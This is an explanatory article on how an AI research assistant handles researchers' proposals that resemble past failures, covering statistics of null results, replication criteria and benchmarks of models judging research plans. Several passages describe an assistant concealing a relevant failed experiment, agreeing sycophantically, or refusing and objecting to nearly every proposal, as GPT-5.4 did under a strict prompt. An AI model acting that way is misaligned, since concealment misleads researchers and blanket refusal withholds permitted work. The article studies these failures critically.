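# How an AI research assistant should respond to human proposals it believes are already refuted

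## What happens when a person proposes an idea the assistant thinks has failed before?

An AI research assistant is a system that helps a person do research by searching the literature, judging ideas, and writing and running experiments. Most current ones are agents, meaning language models that work in a loop with tools such as a search engine, a code editor and computers to run programs on. An assistant can go through published papers and a laboratory's old experiment logs faster than the person it works for, so it often finds earlier attempts at an idea that the person didn't know about, including some that failed. The same thing happens in human laboratories when a technician remembers that a previous student tried the same idea.

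Here, a proposal is an idea that a person asks the assistant to test or build on. A negative result does not show the effect someone hoped for, such as a drug trial in which the treated patients recover no faster than the others. Evidence refutes a proposal when it is strong enough, and close enough to the proposal, to make success very unlikely. Many negative results do not meet this standard. Replication, which tests an earlier claim with new data, is one way to check whether a result holds up.

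### A loss term that did not help last time

Suppose that a researcher is training a language model to answer questions. Training adjusts the model in small steps so as to lower its loss, a number that measures how bad its answers are, and a loss term is one of the quantities that add up to that number. The researcher has noticed that her model often gives different answers to the same question in two different wordings. She asks the assistant to add a second term, a penalty that grows when the two answers disagree:

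total loss = answer loss + w × disagreement penalty

The weight w sets how much the penalty counts. She hopes that penalizing inconsistency will also help the model get more questions right, and she wants the new term in the training run that starts the next morning.

Before changing the code, the assistant searches the team's experiment log and finds one earlier run with nearly the same penalty. A former colleague ran it eight months ago on a model a tenth the size, with w at 0.1. That model answered 71.3% of the test questions correctly, compared with 71.4% for the team's model of the same size without the penalty. The colleague noted "no gain" and moved on. The researcher joined the team later and never saw the entry. The published literature has nothing closer.

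The assistant now thinks the proposal will probably fail. Whether it should think so depends partly on statistics and partly on how similar the two set-ups are. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, raise a similar worry about studies of what AI systems cannot do, because a failure is evidence about one model on one date, and later models may well succeed. The example deliberately includes little evidence, because few people would disagree about what the assistant should do if the log contained fifty failed runs or none.

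### What the assistant can do about it

The assistant has six options, though it can mix them.

1. Comply silently. It adds the term, lets the morning run go ahead and does not mention the log entry.
2. Comply while stating doubts. It does the same work, and tells the researcher that a colleague once tried a similar penalty and saw no gain.
3. Argue first. It holds off, explains why it expects the old result to repeat itself, and waits for her answer.
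4. Run a cheap test. It trains a small model for an hour or two with the penalty and again without it, and brings her the comparison before the morning.
5. Run the full experiment. It trains the full-size model both ways, several times each and with several values of w. This could cost many times what she asked for.
6. Decline. It refuses to add the term.

Complying silently and complying while stating doubts use the same computing time. Stating doubts adds a sentence or two that the researcher can skip, but without them she won't know what the assistant knows. Arguing first uses almost no computing time but takes up her attention, and if she is asleep when the objection arrives, the run misses its slot. The small-scale test uses machine time to save hers, but it shares a weakness with the old run because both use a small model.

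Simply doing what the researcher asks doesn't properly test her idea. If the morning run includes the penalty and no matching run leaves it out, nobody can tell afterwards what the penalty did, because the model's score will also reflect everything else she changed that week. A person who wants to know whether an idea works may type the same request as a person who simply wants it in the model, so the assistant has to work out which is the case. How much room it has to hold off or refuse also depends on its developer's rules.

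Pushback is the assistant's stated objection to a proposal, which can be as mild as the one-line doubt or as firm as a refusal. The researcher may then respond with a challenge, which is a disagreement with something the assistant has said. She might reply that the earlier model was too small to learn consistency. That is a reason, and the assistant may be right to change its mind on hearing it. But if she replies that she has a good feeling about this one, and the assistant then calls the idea promising, it is showing sycophancy, which means agreeing with her because she wants agreement rather than because the evidence supports her.

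An assistant can be sycophantic before anyone has argued, if it finds the log entry about the earlier failure and leaves it out to avoid spoiling the mood. The researcher sees only a cheerful reply and a finished edit, which is also what they would see if the assistant had never searched the log. The two problems need different remedies, because a better search doesn't help when the assistant hides what it finds.

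### Two ways to get it wrong

When the assistant objects to a proposal that would have worked, the researcher either loses an afternoon defending it or gives it up. If she gives it up, her team ends up with a worse model than it could have had, and so does anyone who would have borrowed the method. Hardly any of them will ever know, because nobody runs the experiment that would have exposed the mistake. The objection may also make the log more misleading, since the next person to search it could find the old failure together with a note that the assistant advised against a second try, and mistake the two for independent evidence.

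The assistant misses an objection when it stays silent about a proposal that was bound to fail. The losses from this mistake are easier to see. The researcher loses the days she spent on the run, whoever pays for the computers loses the computing time, and the next experiment in the queue is delayed. She may also be annoyed to learn that the assistant had the log entry all along.

Both definitions depend on how the proposal would have turned out, regardless of how good the assistant's reasons were. An assistant that objects to ten ideas, each with a 10% chance of working, should expect one objection to be wrong even if it estimated every chance correctly. As long as the evidence leaves room for doubt, an assistant can eliminate one kind of error only by making more of the other.

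The trade-off can be awkward. Suppose that of 100 proposals that resemble earlier failures, 80 are bound to fail and 20 would work.

| The assistant | Wrong objections | Missed objections | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| objects to every proposal | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| never objects | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| objects to 60, of which 55 would fail | 5 | 25 | 30 |

The assistant that objects to everything makes the fewest errors, but its objections are useless to the researcher because she would hear the same one whatever she proposed. Ranking these assistants requires judging how harmful each kind of error is. The selective assistant makes 15 fewer wrong objections but misses 25 more valid ones, so it is better only if a wrong objection is more than 25/15, or about 1.7, times as harmful as a missed one.

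The consequences also depend on how the assistant responds. A one-line doubt does little damage if it is wrong, but is easy to ignore if it is right. A refusal is hard to ignore, but does a lot of damage if the assistant is wrong.

### Why this now happens often

People already bring their own ideas to AI systems for judgment. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Scientists looking for a direction often asked the system what to investigate. Those working on a specific research question typically supplied the idea themselves and asked the system to refine or evaluate it, which is roughly the position of the researcher with her loss term. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, also titled *Science at the Frontier*, 68% of the scientists had used ChatGPT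 to develop research ideas. All three authors have ties to OpenAI. Everyone in the sample had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for academics, so the figure describes willing users and not scientists in general.

A broader survey supports this. In *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of the scientists surveyed use some form of AI every day. They reported saving almost seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research, but their experiments did not speed up to match. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 41% of the 637 scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Hall adds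 that the scientists came from online panels, which may have overrepresented heavy AI users.

When many hypotheses are waiting to be tested, failing to object to a doomed one does more harm, because its experiment takes a slot from a better one. But researchers with too many ideas are also glad of a reason to drop one, so they may not challenge a wrong objection. Codreanu, interviewed in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), said that the study had not looked at the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though many seemed worth considering. We therefore can't tell from the backlog how many of them deserve an objection. Gamble also reports that about half of the respondents thought AI was encouraging safer projects in their own work. An assistant that objected to every idea with any past failure would presumably push them further toward safe projects.

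Objections also take time to check. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. When the output is a claim that an idea has failed before, checking it means opening the log, reading the old code and deciding whether the old run was a fair test.

In AI research, the assistant can often run the experiment as well as comment on it. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People at the company still decide which ideas to pursue, and they intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

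OpenAI published newer figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, its agents finished without human help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by the kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so better agents may not explain the whole rise.

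The median researcher's use of agents in October came to $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, as EconoTimes also reported. At the 90th percentile it was $23,000. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts the running time behind those sums at 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. More than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest moment of an average day. A person running four agents does not read everything they write, so an agent that objects to a proposal and waits for a reply may sit idle for hours, while one that goes ahead without waiting will have spent the money by the time anyone reads the objection.

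The same researchers have mixed feelings about the agents' research judgment, which any objection depends on. In interviews, The Rundown AI reports, they criticised that judgment and credited people with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's recent models. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. The people who most often hear an agent say "this won't work" therefore distrust its judgment but expect it to improve, which makes this an odd time to decide how much weight the objection should carry.

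The stock of earlier attempts keeps growing. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a topic, access to the literature and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress. Within weeks the agents had produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that the two researchers expected a full review to take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. But The Rundown AI noted that in October OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-generated mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that relied on it. An assistant that searches records like these will find many more past failures than its user has read about, and some of them will have been caused by a bug in the old run.

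## When does a negative result refute a proposal?

The colleague's log entry contains two scores and the words "no gain". Someone in a hurry might tell the researcher that her idea is already refuted, but people use "refuted" for very different things. It can mean a proof that an idea cannot work, or a counterexample to a general claim. It can also mean a null result (no statistically significant effect) from a study that would very probably have found an effect if there were one, a single failed attempt, or a general belief among experts that something is impossible. Only a proof or a counterexample settles a question for good, and a careless summary can make even those seem to rule out more than they do.

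### Proofs hold only under their assumptions

The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies. The usual way to compute it takes about N log N operations for N samples, and mathematicians spent decades trying to prove that nothing faster exists. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, recounts how each proof came with a restriction. Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof covers only computations in which no constant is larger than one in absolute value. In November 2026 OpenAI dropped the restrictions and proved that the minimum is about N times the square root of log N. For a million samples, this reduces the factor multiplying N from about 20 to about 4.5.

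Morgenstern's theorem is still true, but it refutes a proposal for a faster transform only when the proposal keeps its constants small. An assistant that had summarised the theorem as "N log N is optimal" would have left out the condition on constants, which turned out to matter.

Computer-checked proofs have the same limit. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof, but a person still has to confirm that the statement in the code is the one they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the program, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An assistant could mistake that counterexample for a refutation of the theorem, when it refutes only the mistyped version. Sometimes the code does not state the paper's main theorem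 at all. The post counts around 38 such cases among the roughly 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October. OpenAI never claimed that the code stated the main theorem in those cases, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" may assume it does.

### The belief that multiplication could not get faster

The multiplication method children learn takes about n² single-digit multiplications for two n-digit numbers. Until 1960 people believed that no method could do better. Then Anatoly Karatsuba found one that takes about n^1.585. For two 1,000-digit numbers, that means fewer than 57,000 single-digit multiplications instead of a million, according to Scientific American.

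Others found faster methods, and in 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published one that takes about n log n steps. Most experts thought no faster method was possible. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs fewer steps. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists it among the highlights of a release of hundreds of mathematical results. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls the new bound "utterly ridiculous", since most of the other results in the release "were at least supposed to be true". The algorithm replaces log n with log n raised to a power only 2⁻¹⁸² below one, and it has no practical use yet. But Harvey points out that, as n grows, the improvement becomes far larger than any other since 1971.

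Suppose a student had proposed looking for such an algorithm in September 2026. An assistant could have found many experts who thought the search was hopeless, but no proof that it was. The closest result was conditional. *Lower Bounds for Multiplication via Network Coding* (2019) proved that multiplication circuits need on the order of n log n gates if a certain conjecture about sending messages through networks is true. The new algorithm also works for circuits, so the same theorem now implies that the conjecture is false. An assistant that cited the theorem without its condition would have wrongly told the student that the proposal was already refuted.

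The experts' belief was still some evidence. Aaronson writes that nobody seriously doubted one of the other statements OpenAI proved that day, and that another result was the opposite of what most specialists had expected. The release doesn't show how often experts are right, because it contains only problems the AI solved. Before the assistant looks at any experiment, a belief of this kind should lower its estimate of the chance that a proposal will work. But the belief is weaker evidence than the number of believers suggests, because they often learned the same techniques and got stuck in the same place.

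### How much one failure should change the estimate

In experimental fields, the evidence against a proposal is usually an earlier experiment rather than a proof. How much a negative result counts against the proposal depends mainly on the experiment's power, the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Power rises with the size of the effect and the amount of data, and falls with noise.

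The colleague's comparison probably had very little. Suppose that the test contained 2,000 questions. Luck in the choice of questions would then typically shift each model's score by about one percentage point, and the difference between two independent scores by about 1.4. If the penalty really added a full point, a comparison like this would reach statistical significance only about one time in ten. (Both models answered the same questions, which reduces the noise somewhat.)

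Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns power into an estimate:

chance it works after a null = p × (1 − power) / [p × (1 − power) + (1 − p) × (1 − α)]

Here p is the prior, the chance that the idea works as judged before the test, and α is the false-positive rate, the chance that the test finds an effect when there is none. If 300 of 1,000 proposals work, so that p is 30%, and α is 5%, a test with 50% power misses 150 of the 300 that work and correctly gives a null result for 665 of the 700 that don't. Of the 815 proposals with a null result, 150 would work, or about 18%. A test with 95% power misses only 15 proposals that work, which is about 2% of its 680 null results.

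At the 10% power of the colleague's run, the answer is 29%. The log entry should hardly change the assistant's mind at all.

A second failure is further evidence against a proposal if it is independent of the first. Another test with 50% power would miss half of the 150 good ideas that the earlier one missed, leaving 75 among the roughly 707 proposals that failed both tests, or 11%. But suppose the second team copied the first team's code, and the power was only 50% because half of all such programs contain a bug that hides the effect. A bug that spoiled the first test would also spoil the second, so the estimate would stay at about 18% however many times people ran the program. Failures can also share a dataset, a model or a mistaken measure of success. When agents start from one another's notes, ten logged failures can easily provide no more evidence than one.

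People are bad at this arithmetic. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) described sets of four experiments to psychology researchers and asked how likely the underlying theory was to be true. In the larger of their two surveys, the 1,334 participants knew that the prior was 50%, the power 50% and the false-positive rate 5%. When all four experiments had failed, they put the probability at 24% on average, but Bayes' rule gives 7%. With 80% power, the correct figure would have been 0.2%. When one experiment had succeeded and three had failed, they answered 34%, but the correct figure is 59%. Only about 2% of the participants reasoned in line with Bayes' rule, and many seem to have counted successes and failures like votes.

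So a log with three failures and one success can support a proposal, provided that the tests were weak and the success was reported honestly. If people tried several analyses and kept the best one, the real false-positive rate might be 20% instead of 5%, and the 59% would fall to 38%.

### Showing that an effect is absent or too small to matter

Bayes' rule requires a prior, and people may not agree on one. Statisticians have other ways to distinguish failing to find an effect from having evidence that there is no effect large enough to matter.

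In an equivalence test, the team first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, and it should do so before seeing the data. Suppose the researcher would not bother with a penalty that added less than half a point. The team then tests whether the data rule out effects of half a point or more in either direction, by checking whether the 90% confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) lies wholly between −0.5 and +0.5. The colleague's result was −0.1, and with the noise assumed above the interval would run from about −2.5 to +2.3, which rules out almost nothing of interest. If many more runs and questions had cut the noise to 0.2 points, the interval would be about −0.4 to +0.2, and the team could conclude that any gain in that set-up is too small to bother with, but not that the effect is exactly zero.

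The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn designed his "small telescopes" test for a different situation, in which one study reports an effect and a later replication does not find it. The test first calculates the effect size that the original study would have had only a 33% chance of detecting, which is about half a standard deviation for a study with 20 people in each of two groups. It then checks whether the replication's effect is significantly smaller than this. If it is, the original study was too small to have reliably detected the effect. One may then stop treating the original as evidence, although a small effect could still exist. The test would be useful if the researcher had taken her penalty from a published paper, but it doesn't apply to the log entry alone, because nobody had claimed a positive result.

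A replication Bayes factor also compares an original study with a replication. It measures how much more probable the new data are under an effect like the one the original study found than under no effect. If the data are ten times as probable under no effect, a 30% prior probability that the original effect is real falls to about 4%. A replication Bayes factor can therefore provide evidence that an effect is absent, which an ordinary significance test cannot. But it compares only two possibilities, and an effect a third as large as the original might fit the data better than either.

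### Half of the papers replicated, depending on the criterion

The largest recent set of replications shows how much the choice of method matters. It comes from SCORE, a programme on the credibility of social and behavioural science funded by the US defence research agency DARPA (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replication teams used the original materials where they could, had their plans reviewed and registered them in advance.

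The most common criterion for replication is a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original, and 49.3% of the papers met it. About 40% showed no significant effect, and about 10% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

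Tyner and colleagues then applied twelve more criteria, and the share of successes ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. An invented pair of studies built from their medians illustrates why. The original study found a correlation of 0.25 among 206 people, and the replication found a correlation of 0.10 among 545. Under standard formulas, this pair has the following results, shown next to the share of real papers that passed.

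| Criterion | What counts as success | Invented pair | Papers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | Both studies pooled give a significant effect | Success | 74.8% |
| Small telescopes | Replication effect is not significantly below the 33%-power size | Success | 69% |
| Replication Bayes factor | New data fit the original effect better than zero | Success, by 1.3 to 1 | 50% |
| Statistical significance | Replication alone is significant, with the same pattern | Success | 49.3% |
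| Default Bayes factor | New data favour an effect by more than 10 to 1 | Failure | 35% |
| Replication's confidence interval | Interval includes the original effect size | Failure | 28.6% |

The verdicts conflict because the criteria measure different things. Pooling the studies is lenient, since every original was positive and its data count again. The confidence-interval criterion is strict because it requires an effect of the same size, so a real but smaller effect fails. Criteria also differ in how they treat unclear data. Under small telescopes, a replication succeeds unless it shows that the effect is too small, whereas the default Bayes factor requires strong evidence in favour. The correspondence test, which combines a test for a difference between the two effect sizes with an equivalence test, can come out "indeterminate". The team left those cases out and could use the test for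 only 108 papers.

"It failed to replicate" can therefore mean that there is probably no effect, or that the effect is real but less than half as large as first reported. A researcher who wants to build on the effect would act differently in the two cases. The replication teams' own verdicts almost always followed statistical significance, so an assistant that repeats a verdict reports only the crudest of these measures.

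Low power to detect small effects also makes the null results harder to interpret. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. But a sample of 545 people has only about a 65% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, the typical size the replications found. If the prior probability of an effect that size were 30%, a null result would lower it to 14%.

Replication criteria sometimes agree more closely. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments with samples 3.5 times as large on average. By significance, 54% replicated, and by small telescopes, 58% did, though only 35% gave strong evidence for the effect on a default Bayes factor. In the 12 that failed on significance, the average effect was 5% or less of the original. A null result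 with an estimate that close to zero is much more damaging to a proposal than one with half the original effect and a wide margin of error.

For SCORE, Tyner and colleagues chose only positive claims to replicate and excluded papers that claimed a null result. Their figures show how often reported successes hold up, so an assistant that has found an old failure can't use them to estimate how often reported failures hold up.

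### Whether the old test covered the new proposal

Even a precise null result may be about something else, as the colleague's would be if the penalty behaves differently in a full-size model.

Bayes' rule can take this into account. Suppose the old test had 95% power and a 5% false positive rate for the small model, and that a penalty which helps the large model has a 40% chance of also helping the small one. If the researcher's proposal works, the old test had a 41% chance of coming out positive (40% of 95% plus 60% of 5%). A null result would therefore lower a 30% prior to about 21%, rather than the 2% it would reach if the test had 95% power for her proposal itself. The 40% is a judgment about how models behave at different sizes, and the old experiment could not supply it, however carefully it was run.

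Replication researchers have to make the same judgment. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama in its materials. A team that repeats it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Which choice repeats the original experiment depends on what the original claim was about.

An experiment never tests a hypothesis by itself. Predicting a result also requires auxiliary assumptions, for example that the instruments work and the sample is suitable. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. The philosopher and physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it in 1951.

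A failed prediction can mean that the theory is wrong or that some other assumption is. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and blamed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, some astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

In psychology, this argument often appears as the "hidden moderators" defence. A moderator is a condition that changes the size of an effect, such as the participants' culture. Someone whose finding fails to replicate can suggest that the new study lacked a condition nobody had noticed. That does happen, and Tyner and colleagues name unrecognised moderators among the reasons one failed replication doesn't prove the original claim wrong.

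The defence can excuse any failure, since no two studies are identical. People who use it also tend to understate how much it weakens the original claim. If an effect appears only under conditions that nobody can name, the claim was too general and nobody else can rely on it. Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychology findings with participants from dozens of countries, found in 2018 that results depended more on which effect the teams tested than on where they tested it. This is a reason to be sceptical when a psychologist blames the sample, but it doesn't carry over to machine learning, where researchers know that some methods behave differently at different sizes.

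A hidden moderator deserves attention when the person defending it says what it is and accepts a test that could prove them wrong. Suppose the researcher blames the small size of her colleague's model. If she is right, the benefit should grow with model size, and testing three or four modest sizes should be enough to show it. If the benefit stays flat and she then blames the data, the assistant has good reason to lower its estimate that the proposal works.

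### What goes wrong in machine-learning experiments

Machine learning has its own auxiliary assumptions, and the colleague's two-word note leaves all of them unchecked.

Random seeds can produce a negative result even when a proposal works. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the model's starting values and the order of its examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds will end with different scores. If seeds typically shift a score by half a point, then comparing one run with another has about 0.7 points of noise from seeds alone. Only more runs would reduce that noise; a longer test would not.

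Tuning is often a bigger problem. The team had presumably adjusted its standard training recipe over months, while the colleague tried the penalty once, at a weight of 0.1, which may have been too low to have an effect. The penalty may also need a different learning rate, the setting that controls how far the model moves at each step. An untuned new method that matches a well-tuned old one may be promising.

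A test on a small model can underestimate or overestimate how much a proposal would help a large one. The large model may have the capacity to benefit from a consistency penalty when the small one doesn't, or it may already give consistent answers and have nothing to gain.

A bug could also explain the negative result. If a mistake in the code kept the penalty from affecting training, the model would score about the same as one without the penalty, which is consistent with 71.3% against 71.4%. If the colleague saved the models, the assistant can easily check whether the penalised model disagreed with itself less often. If it didn't, the run never tested the researcher's idea that less disagreement leads to more right answers. The failure is much stronger evidence against that idea if disagreement fell sharply and accuracy stayed the same.

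A result can also depend on how the data are analysed. In another part of SCORE, which the Center for Open Science summarises, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers, and 24% of the reanalyses ended with no effect or an inconclusive result. Similarly, a "no gain" in a log may depend on which test set the colleague chose or when they stopped training.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

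The best-known case of people stretching a refutation too far involves neural networks. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple network that learns to sort inputs into two classes. In its most basic form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is greater than a threshold t and 0 otherwise.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons have severe limits. The standard illustration is a perceptron with weights a and b that should output 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

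- With both inputs off the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so t is at least 0.
- With one input on the output must be 1, so a and b are each greater than t.
- With both on, the sum a + b is therefore greater than 2t, which is at least t. The output is 1, and it should have been 0.

No choice of weights avoids the contradiction, so the proposal was refuted for this kind of network, and more data or a faster computer would not have helped.

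Adding a layer removes the problem. One unit in the middle can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are, and the output unit can subtract the second signal from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could do more. They doubted that studying them would lead anywhere, but presented this as an intuition that others should examine. Interest in neural networks fell during the 1970s, though historians disagree about how much the book contributed. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train the middle layers to do useful work. Today's language models have many layers and are still trained with backpropagation.

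The pessimists of 1970 had reason to doubt neural networks, because nobody had a good way to train a network with several layers and computers were slow. An assistant at the time could fairly have told a student that the theorem ruled out single-layer networks for some tasks and that experts doubted networks with more layers would do better. It would have been wrong to call neural networks refuted, because the experts' intuition about multilayer networks had not been proven.

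### When to use the word "refuted"

The colleague's log entry comes nowhere near the standard, and the assistant should describe it as one small attempt. Before it calls any proposal refuted, it should go through these checks:

1. Identify the evidence. Expert opinion and single weak attempts are reasons for doubt, and the assistant should describe them as such.
2. If there is a proof, confirm that the proposal meets every one of its assumptions.
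3. If there is an experiment, choose the smallest effect that would matter and check that the data rule it out.
4. Confirm that the old experiment actually did what it was supposed to do, for instance that the penalty reduced disagreement.
5. List the differences between the old set-up and the new one, and estimate how likely the idea is to work in the new one even though it failed in the old.
6. Count failures that share code, data or a model as closer to one failure than to several.

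## How often is an AI right that a proposal will fail?

An assistant can do all of these checks and still be wrong, because some of them depend on its own judgment, such as how likely an idea is to work in a large model after it failed in a small one. Nobody seems to have measured directly how often an assistant is right when it tells a researcher that an idea has already failed. But there are tests of related skills, and models are much better at some than others. These skills include spotting a flawed plan, predicting an experiment's result and forecasting whether a published finding will replicate.

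### Models approve most unsound plans

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can spot a flawed research plan before anyone carries it out. The team started with 35,209 submissions from 2022 to 2026 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference where reviewers score a paper's soundness separately from its novelty and presentation. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed with each other. They labelled a paper sound if its average soundness score was 3 or more and unsound if it was 2 or less, and dropped the rest. One model then turned each paper into a proposal by extracting the hypothesis and planned experiments without the results, and another checked the extract against the paper. This left 1,099 proposals, 641 sound and 458 unsound.

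A proposal is sound in this sense if its experiments could properly test its hypothesis. Typical flaws are an unfair comparison, test data that leaks into training, and a measure that doesn't fit the claim. The label does not indicate whether the hypothesis is true. For example, the researcher's plan to add her penalty to the morning run without a matching run for comparison is unsound, even if the penalty works. SoundnessBench therefore measures how well a model can judge whether an experiment would properly test an idea, rather than whether the idea would work.

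The team gave the proposals to 12 models, using two prompts. With the standard prompt, the models had to assess each proposal and give a verdict. On average, they judged 74.0% of the unsound proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones to be sound. With the strict prompt, they had to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong, and those rates fell to 19.9% and 36.2%.

The ICLR reviewers had read whole papers, so disappointing results may have lowered their soundness scores. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. Under the standard prompt, the models still passed 64.8% of the proposals these researchers labeled unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so it isn't clear how often two experts would have agreed.

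ScholarEval looks up related papers before it scores an idea, but at a demanding setting it still approved 65.7% of the unsound proposals, along with 73.3% of the sound ones. Models do detect glaring flaws. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals but only 1% of the altered versions.

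### A stricter assistant is not a better judge

An assistant can make fewer of one kind of mistake in two ways. It can change its threshold, which is how much doubt it needs before it objects. Or it can improve its discrimination, which is how well its doubts separate the bad proposals from the good ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, measures discrimination with a number called d′ ("d-prime"):

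d′ = z(share of unsound proposals it objects to) − z(share of sound proposals it objects to)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. An assistant whose objections are unrelated to whether a proposal is sound has a d′ of 0. If an assistant only lowers its threshold for objecting, it objects to more of both sound and unsound proposals, and its d′ stays the same.

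Under the standard prompt, the average model objected to 26.0% of the unsound proposals and 8.2% of the sound ones, a d′ (a measure of how well it told the two apart) of about 0.75. Under the strict prompt, it objected to 80.1% and 63.8%, and d′ was about 0.49. If the strict prompt had only lowered the threshold for objecting, models that caught 80.1% of the unsound proposals would have objected to about 54% of the sound ones instead of 64%. So the strict prompt made the models more likely to object and, on these averages, somewhat worse at telling unsound proposals from sound ones.

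How often an objection is right also depends on how many proposals are unsound. Suppose 300 of 1,000 proposals are unsound. With the standard prompt, the average model objects to 78 of the unsound proposals and 57 of the 700 sound ones, so about 58% of its objections are right. With the strict prompt, it objects to 240 unsound proposals and 447 sound ones, so about 35% of its objections are right, compared with 30% for an assistant that objected to every proposal.

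| Model and prompt | Objects to unsound proposals | Objects to sound proposals | d′ | Objections that are right if 30% are unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12, standard | 26.0% | 8.2% | 0.75 | 58% |
| Average of 12, strict | 80.1% | 63.8% | 0.49 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 28.2% | 2.8% | 1.33 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 72.2% | 33.6% | 1.01 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 64.6% | 25.4% | 1.04 | 52% |
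| GPT-5.4, strict | 100% | 100% | none | 30% |

The last two columns are illustrations computed from the published rates. The first two rows use averages over models with very different thresholds, which tends to make d′ look smaller than it is for a typical model. But the rows for single models show why a developer can't fix an assistant that objects too rarely just by telling it to be stricter. GPT-5.4 rejected everything under the strict prompt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 responded far more sensibly, but its objections went from mostly right to wrong slightly more than half the time.

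### Predicting which of two ideas will win

A sound experiment can still test an idea that doesn't work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results, and asked models which method had won on more benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 older pairs and connected it to a paper search. This system was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Models without the extra training, including OpenAI's o3, scored about 50%, even with the same search.

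Wen and colleagues presented each pair twice, in both orders, and counted a model as wrong if its two answers disagreed. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored about 25%, so a score of 50% may understate the untuned models' ability.

Published pairs may also be easier than the choices researchers actually face. On ideas from an unpublished set of 35 projects, the system's accuracy fell to 63.6%. That is better than guessing, but an assistant this accurate would still often steer a researcher away from the better idea.

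Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 difficult pairs. The experts' majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, while the system was right on 64.4%. Picking the best expert on each topic after the fact raised the human score to 60.0%. The gap between the majority vote and the system is seven pairs, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each judgment. A researcher who has worked on her own idea for months may know much that these experts didn't.

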